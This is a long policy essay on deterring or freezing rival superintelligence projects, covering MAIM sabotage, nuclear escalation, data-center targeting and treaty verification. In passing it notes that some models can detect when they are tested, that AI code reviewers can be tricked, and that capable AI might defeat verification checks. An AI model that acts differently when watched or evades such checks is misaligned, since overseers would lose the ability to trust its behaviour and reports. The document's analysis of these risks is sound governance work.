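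### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI company founder Alexandr Wang argued that a government with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other country, and one that lost control of it could endanger them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to either outcome, and a government that expected this would have less reason to race for dominance. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

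A government would first spy on the rival project and covertly disrupt it. If that failed, the government could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would slow the project and give its owner a chance to back down before the later ones.

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack, which makes it a form of preventive strike. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program, and argues that MAIM can work even if nobody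 can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the deterrent is the risk of losing the project.

MAIM is stable only if each government can see what the other is building and can damage it, and if both share an understanding of which actions would provoke which response. Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and hope for inspections later. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to stay within a narrow range, tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but loose enough for a rival government to watch the project and interfere with it. Even then, they rate the risk of war as high.

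This would require each government to deliberately leave its most valuable project exposed. Karl Mueller of the research institute RAND notes in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that in the United States, those projects also belong to several private companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

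In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both. One defender replied that AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have reasons to attack them, and that governments should try to preserve both conditions.

### Could a rival see the danger in time?

In 1994 inspectors could watch the fuel rods at Yongbyon, but nobody can watch an AI project as closely. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centers are an unreliable guide to progress because a better algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had taken much less money and infrastructure to build than leading American models. Senior officials in Washington said R1 surprised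 them.

Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, take this for a race to superintelligence, and trigger needless sabotage. Or they might miss a powerful new design until it was too late.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous moments are rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any month that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that analysts would detect this 90 percent of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other months. In 1,000 months they would raise about 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three in four would be wrong.

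Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is true, but a government that relies on sabotage needs accurate warning more than one that prepares to absorb a surprise does. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for surprises by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defenses against AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, combined with mutual restraint, to threats of preventive war.

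David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt advanced AI development, argues that MAIM's reasoning is circular. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he notes that the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but a government needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat.

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks's main candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Abecassis thinks this comes too late and too gradually. AI systems already help with AI research, and their share of the work can grow a little at a time, so a country might never plainly cross the line. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. Developers cannot reliably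 predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no enemy has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a rival could learn from early sabotage that it had gone too far.

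An attack that blacked out the country would be unmistakable, so the only uncertainty would be about the response. With AI research, a government may also be unsure whether the other side has done anything wrong, so the power grid is only a loose comparison. In 1994, the most important line North Korea could cross was reprocessing spent fuel, which it could do on a large scale in only one known building, and inspectors were watching that building.

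A government may abandon even a clear red line. In June 1994 the Clinton administration dropped its demand about the fuel-rod evidence within weeks of breaking off talks over it. Abecassis would draw the line for AI earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor than research.

### Could an attacker find the target?

Large data centers are easy to find. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite photographs to track one of China's largest, which Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia. Analysts used moving fans on the cooling towers and, in one case, cars parked outside to tell when buildings started operating.

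The site's computers use about 170 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. That is about seven times the heat output of the small reactor at Yongbyon. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a data center would be hard to move underground, partly because of this heat.

Horinger also shows how far China is behind in hardware. It has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit of measurement. Cottier and Bye (2026) put this at roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then.

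Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei is producing about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful. US export controls are a major reason for this gap. Epoch AI expects China's shortage of advanced memory to ease by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

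However, China's AI program is spread over many sites. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 1,000 Chinese data centers, run by over 60 companies, with more than 24 gigawatts of capacity. The American total is 56 gigawatts. These figures cover data centers of every kind. Satellite photographs can show that a data center is running, but not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or streaming video.

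Some of China's computing power is in other countries. ServerNews, a Russian trade site relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that in 2026 China has remote access to foreign cloud computing equivalent to 1 million H100s, about twelve times Horinger's capacity. It forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Strikes on Chinese territory would leave all of this foreign capacity intact. The United States would do better to press the companies that rent out the chips. That is safer than bombing but depends on other governments' cooperation.

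### Would destroying the data centers end the program?

A country that lost a large data center could probably replace the buildings within a few years. According to Epoch AI, the buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average to go from the start of work on the outer structure to running at nearly full capacity, a third of the time the small reactor at Yongbyon took. China might find it harder to replace the chips than the buildings, since export controls limit what it can buy and make.

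A simple formula gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and an attack destroys a share *f* of it. If growth then resumes at the old pace, the delay is

log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) years

Destroying half of a country's AI chips would delay it by one year, and destroying 90 percent would delay it by a little over three. Abecassis says that Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Destroying that share of a country's AI chips would delay it by about two months.

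The models would be much harder to destroy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. That makes it even easier to hide than North Korea's plutonium, and its owner can make any number of copies. Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their best models, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, so nobody could now destroy every copy of those models. Running a surviving copy would still take chips, but far fewer than training a new model.

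Force would not undo the theft of a model either. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. MAIM's defender replied that theft is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That may make the weaker country feel safer, but it does not help the leading country keep its advantage. The rival's researchers would also probably survive an attack on their data center, as most of Yongbyon's engineers would have.

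Abecassis has often seen players in tabletop exercises covertly sabotage each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not halt them. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that a country that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may give it little reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions if it rejected every offer to negotiate. This is a good argument for using sabotage to gain time, much like the argument for delaying North Korea, but a weaker one for deterrence, because a government that thinks it could win permanent dominance might accept a delay of a year or two.

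### A rival with nuclear weapons

North Korea probably had no usable nuclear weapon in 1994, and its conventional forces were enough to make Perry hold back. China has a nuclear arsenal that could destroy American cities. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that even superintelligence is unlikely to change that.

To disarm China, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. China could add decoys and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defense would not fully protect the attacker, because a country can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways.

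Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome may outbid a stronger one. His main example is present-day North Korea, which the United States cannot safely invade despite having a much larger economy and thousands more warheads.

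His chapter is mostly about conquest, however, and China would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over a single damaged data center. Mueller thinks some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response. But nobody, perhaps not even the government under attack, would know in advance exactly where that limit was. Crippling a large AI industry by bombing would take many strikes, and the other side could easily mistake them for the start of a wider war, as North Korea might have done with a strike on Yongbyon.

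Cyberattacks carry some of this risk too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which could deter China from sabotaging American AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point to similar warnings as evidence that vague threats work. If they are right, such threats might also protect the projects that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work.

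The two sides disagree most about what superintelligence could do. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might let one country overcome another's nuclear deterrent. If so, its rivals would have a strong reason to act early. But the country they attacked would still have working nuclear weapons. Fear of future domination can make a government more willing to accept the risk of nuclear war without reducing that risk.

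### Which allies would pay?

A war in 1994 would have hurt South Korea most. A war between the United States and China would probably be most dangerous for Taiwan, which China claims, and for Japan and South Korea, which host American forces. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific. Taiwan and South Korea also make many of the advanced chips that AI companies need, so a war over China's data centers could disrupt the chip supply that America's own lead in AI depends on.

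These allies might have less chance to object than South Korea did. South Koreans could see many of the American preparations in 1994, but a covert operation against a data center would not require such visible preparations. Allied governments might learn about it only when China responded, perhaps against them.

Allies could also favor action. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's allies to be alarmed if it let AIs design their successors with little human oversight, because losing control of those AIs would harm the allies too.

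### How long would the attacker have?

Clinton had several months to try sanctions and then talks. With AI, the time available depends on how quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years. Abecassis reports that others think it could happen too quickly for a rival to notice and respond.

MAIM's gradual escalation works only if the longer estimates of the time available to act are right. A government with a year could disrupt a project, wait to see whether the rival backed down, and then decide whether to go further. If it had only two weeks, it would have to choose between doing nothing and moving quickly to the most dangerous steps, and it would have less time to find out whether the alarm was false.

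Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how close the other is. She thinks faster and more open progress could reduce the danger of miscalculation. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, disagrees because he thinks speed is one reason companies and governments cut corners on safety.

The computing gap gives the United States time. A preventive attack makes sense only if the attacker expects to lose a lot of power soon, and Horinger is nowhere near overtaking the largest American data center. But the American lead may be smaller than the hardware gap suggests. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of AI models, and Wildeford and Delaney put it only about six months behind in 2025. Better algorithms or foreign computing could let China catch up sooner than its own chip production suggests.

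### Why sabotage is more likely than bombing

A simple calculation shows how a government might weigh attacks of different sizes. Let *q* be the amount by which an attack reduces the chance of domination by a rival, and *r* the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war. If domination would do harm *D* and nuclear war harm *N*, the attack is better than doing nothing when

*q* × *D* > *r* × *N*

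The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Attack | Reduction in the chance of domination | Increase in the chance of nuclear war | How bad domination must be for the attack to beat doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 5 percentage points | 0.2 points | More than 4% as bad as nuclear war |
| Bombing data centers | 20 percentage points | 5 points | More than 25% as bad as nuclear war |

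A government that thought domination by a rival would be a tenth as bad as nuclear war would choose sabotage but not bombing, while one that thought it half as bad would prefer bombing. This is the best argument that the restraints of 1994 might fail to protect a rival's AI program. Nobody in 1994 thought a nuclear-armed North Korea could take over the United States, but a government that expected a rival's AI to end its independence might accept losses that Clinton would not.

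Fearon's view would make bombing much harder to justify, because losing the AI race would be much less harmful if nuclear weapons still protected a country from a rival with superintelligence. Leaders' beliefs about this protection could matter more than whether it is real. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival already feels insecure.

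Sabotage is tempting partly because it can be cheap. Mueller points out that a cheap attack may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Sabotage also lets the victim avoid a public confrontation, as Israel's silence about its 2007 strike did for Syria. But attacks small enough to hide may do little damage.

A government that relied on sabotage would probably have to keep doing it, and the risk would add up. If each operation carried a 0.2 percent chance of nuclear war, one operation a month would carry a risk of about 2.4 percent a year and 11 percent over five years. The five-year risk is more than twice that of the single bombing campaign in the example.

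The restraints on attacking China therefore seem stronger than those on attacking North Korea were, at least for large, open attacks. The United States could probably slow a Chinese AI project, but it has no evident way to destroy China's AI program without unacceptable consequences. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, but the Korean case offers little evidence about it because the 1994 plan was for an open attack.

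### When the weaker side makes the threat

In Korea, the stronger country considered attacking the weaker one. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), either side could attack the other's AI program, and the weaker side may have more reason to do so. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, says rivals "would not stand idly by" if the United States were about to gain a monopoly on power. It also calls for the United States to warn rivals against destabilizing projects of their own.

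If China's leaders came to believe the American lead was about to become permanent, waiting would look worse to them than it ever did to Clinton. Mueller compares this to Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation helped lead a weaker country into a disastrous war. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of either sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

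But China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, steal what it can, and try to use the technology more effectively. It would then have little reason to sabotage the projects it was learning from. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

China would face many of the same obstacles as the United States. America's AI industry is large and spread out, its models are easy to copy, and the country has nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney describe how Washington could reject MAIM by protecting its data centers, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. They consider this risky but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear red lines. It would preserve America's chance of winning the race but give China less information and more reason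 to fear the result.

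## Whether a freeze on AI development could be negotiated and checked

If force cannot stop a rival's AI program without unacceptable harm, governments could try a freeze that inspectors can check, as Clinton did in 1994. No two governments have agreed to one for AI, but researchers have written detailed proposals.

### What the proposals would freeze

The most complete draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, who modeled its preamble on the NPT's. The draft limits training runs by their total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Member countries would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Developers would need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs.

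Under the draft agreement, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead a governing council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. An oversized training run, a hidden cluster or a banned research project would each be a breach. Members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project if necessary, so the draft retains something like MAIM as a last resort.

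AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different agreement, called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. The agreement would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. It also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", another idea related to MAIM.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a smaller step that companies could take without a treaty. Each company would use no more than 15 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable, down from 64 percent in their example. It would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities work or other work, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Exceeding the cap or misreporting the totals would be a breach. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about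 a year, and say governments should use that time to agree on something more durable.

That cap depends on what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to relabel their projects to get around the cap, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. North Korea's central promise, not to reprocess its fuel, was much easier to define.

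### Which checks work now

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on AI research. The easiest to start are familiar methods such as spying, interviewing researchers and rewarding whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher suggests that an AI agreement could also offer them and their families asylum.

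| Check | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Yes | May miss a small, disciplined project |
| Inspectors living at known companies and data centers | Yes, if the host agrees | See only declared sites |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Mostly, since few companies make advanced chips | Does not find chips already sold |
| AI review of a company's code | Partly; similar tools look for bugs | The company may hide code or trick the reviewer |
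| Telling what known chips are doing | Needs more research | Owners can disguise the work |
| Proving what data a model trained on | Needs more research | Hard to define forbidden data |
| Chips that report or limit their own use | Needs new hardware | Does not cover older chips |

Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips until tamper-resistant ones exist. Remote monitoring software is not yet good enough, and an owner could refuse to install it.

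Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators with about the same access as its own risk staff. The evaluators would monitor, among other things, how the company divides its computing power. This resembles the American practice of stationing government inspectors at nuclear power plants, but China would have little reason to rely on evaluators invited by an American company.

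Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group with Chinese and Western members, consider in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how the two countries could develop checks that both trust. They divide the methods into human oversight, technical proof and monitoring built into infrastructure, and caution that some are much less mature than others.

### Counting chips instead of fuel rods

Inspectors could count North Korea's spent fuel rods, which were all in one pond. China's chips are in more than 1,000 data centers, and most do ordinary work that nobody wants to stop. To check a freeze, inspectors would have to find out both where the chips were and what they were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the start, because finding a secret data center later would be difficult.

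Small counting errors would also matter more than they did with plutonium. One percent of the plutonium in the pond was about 250 grams, far too little for a bomb. One percent of the computing power at Colossus 2, the largest American data center, is equal to about 12,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent of its top speed, each H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together, they could pass the draft treaty's limit in two and a half days and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in eight months. They would use perhaps 17 megawatts of power, a noticeable but not unusual amount for an industrial site.

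In 1992 inspectors could date North Korea's plutonium from its radioactive decay. A finished AI model has no comparable property that shows when it was made. The closest substitute is to test models for improvements that declared work cannot explain. But inspectors would need access to the models, and Scher notes that some models can detect when they are being tested.

### Better algorithms as the second route

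The Agreed Framework froze plutonium production, but nobody checked for uranium enrichment. A limit on the size of training runs would leave a similar gap, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and that the company had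 recommended 10²⁵ since June.

Suppose a model takes *C* FLOP to train today, the legal limit is *L*, and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year. Developers could then train an equally capable model within the limit after

t = ln(*C* / *L*) / ln(*g*) years

If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.6 years. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 4.2 years.

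Better algorithms could undermine an AI freeze more thoroughly than uranium enrichment undermined the North Korean one, because they make every permitted or hidden chip more useful, whereas North Korea's centrifuges did nothing for its frozen reactor. The draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s, which would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, the same chips could get the same result in 50 days.

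Scher and colleagues would ban some research for this reason, but small experiments are very hard to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, which is less than half the number the draft lets people keep unmonitored.

Scher guesses that a research ban would still cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most companies and investors obey the law. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 percent would stretch the 2.6 years to 26. How long the halt lasted would then depend mainly on the research ban, which is the hardest part to check.

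Larger experiments are easier to detect, and developers often need them. Many algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A team with a few hidden chips might therefore not learn which of its ideas were worth using, and it would benefit less from those ideas.

This favors limits on research computing as well as on training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

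(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If a company cut the share of its computing used for research from 64 percent to 15 percent and kept the same research labor, its progress would slow to about 52 percent of its earlier speed. Progress would slow further if AI systems did much of that labor, because they need chips too.

Another approach is to limit results. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text. Companies would pass each limit only once they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Better algorithms reduce the loss, as extra chips do, so this limit would cover part of the second route. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

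### What a rival would want in return

North Korea wanted energy and diplomatic recognition. China already has full diplomatic relations with the United States and a veto at the United Nations, so Washington would have to offer something else. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as incentives. They also mention economic sanctions for countries that need more persuasion.

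The most obvious incentive to offer China would be advanced chips, which American export controls now keep from it. The United States could sell them for use only at monitored sites. This would resemble the 1994 offer of light-water reactors to North Korea, but with more risk for the United States, because China would keep working chips if it quit early, whereas North Korea would have had only empty buildings.

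Washington might also want compensation, because the leading country would lose the most from a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead, which they estimate at about six months.

### Whether a later government would keep the promise

The Agreed Framework collapsed less than two years after Clinton left office. Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last decades, and the United States elects a president every four years. A treaty would be harder to abandon than the political agreement of 1994, but the Senate would have to approve it. China changes leaders less often, but a later Chinese government could also decide the halt no longer suited it.

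A government that left the freeze could resume work very quickly. All the chips at Colossus 2 working together could in theory complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two and a half days. The run would take longer in practice, but probably not the months North Korea needed to process its stored fuel. Scher and colleagues considered having countries scrap their chips and chip factories, but decided against it to preserve useful AI. Scrapping them could delay a return to dangerous development by a decade or more.

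Barnett and Scher propose that governments first build an "Off Switch" (the laws, institutions and technology needed to halt AI development) and decide later whether to use it. A new president who opposed a halt might still want to know what China was doing, so the monitoring could outlast a change in policy. But as with the Agreed Framework, governments might never reach the hardest step.

### When both sides freeze

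The largest difference from 1994 is that most of these proposals would restrict both countries. North Korea froze its program and the United States and its allies paid, but nobody inspected American plutonium plants. Under the draft AI treaty, inspectors would work in both American and Chinese data centers, close to companies' most valuable secrets. The American-Soviet and American-Russian arms treaties, from SALT I to New START, are a better model. Scher notes that these treaties let each side monitor the other by its own means, such as satellites, and barred interference with that monitoring.

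A mutual freeze needs less outside payment, because each country gets the other's restraint in return. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a game to set out the usual argument for racing. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

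Inspections can change that choice. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheater with probability *d*, after which both sides race. If *T* is the payoff from cheating undetected, *R* from mutual restraint and *P* from a race, then keeping the agreement is better when

*d* > (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs above, inspectors need to catch cheating more than half the time. If secretly winning is worth 12 points instead of 4, they need to catch it more than 90 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but the more a government believes superintelligence would let it permanently control its rivals, the better the inspections have to be and the harder a freeze becomes.

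Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that proponents of racing misjudge these payoffs. The winner of a race might lose control of its AI or provoke a war, and might not gain the power to dominate anyone. If leaders shared this view, they might prefer mutual restraint even to undetected cheating, and an agreement would need much less policing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore consider cooperation a realistic alternative. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

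### How a country might evade a freeze

Some of the best arguments for pessimism come from people who support a halt. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most AI research. A hidden project would then need only chips, not human experts who might inform on it or be interviewed by inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very difficult to design checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

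Plan A is especially vulnerable to secret projects because it would publish new algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) argues that publishing them is safe only if inspectors monitor every cluster powerful enough to use them, and that Kaplan's figures suggest such clusters may be smaller than the planners assumed. Another commenter replied that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, so its strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, inspectors would have more time to find hidden clusters, but sixfold annual gains would use it up quickly.

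A temporary cap on known companies looks much easier to check than a halt lasting decades. But Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in a supplement that determined cheating would defeat their basic audit. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company reporting the permitted 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That would still be less than a third of the 64 percent in their example, so the cap could slow known companies even if some cheated. The cap would not affect a government project whose chips the auditors had never found.
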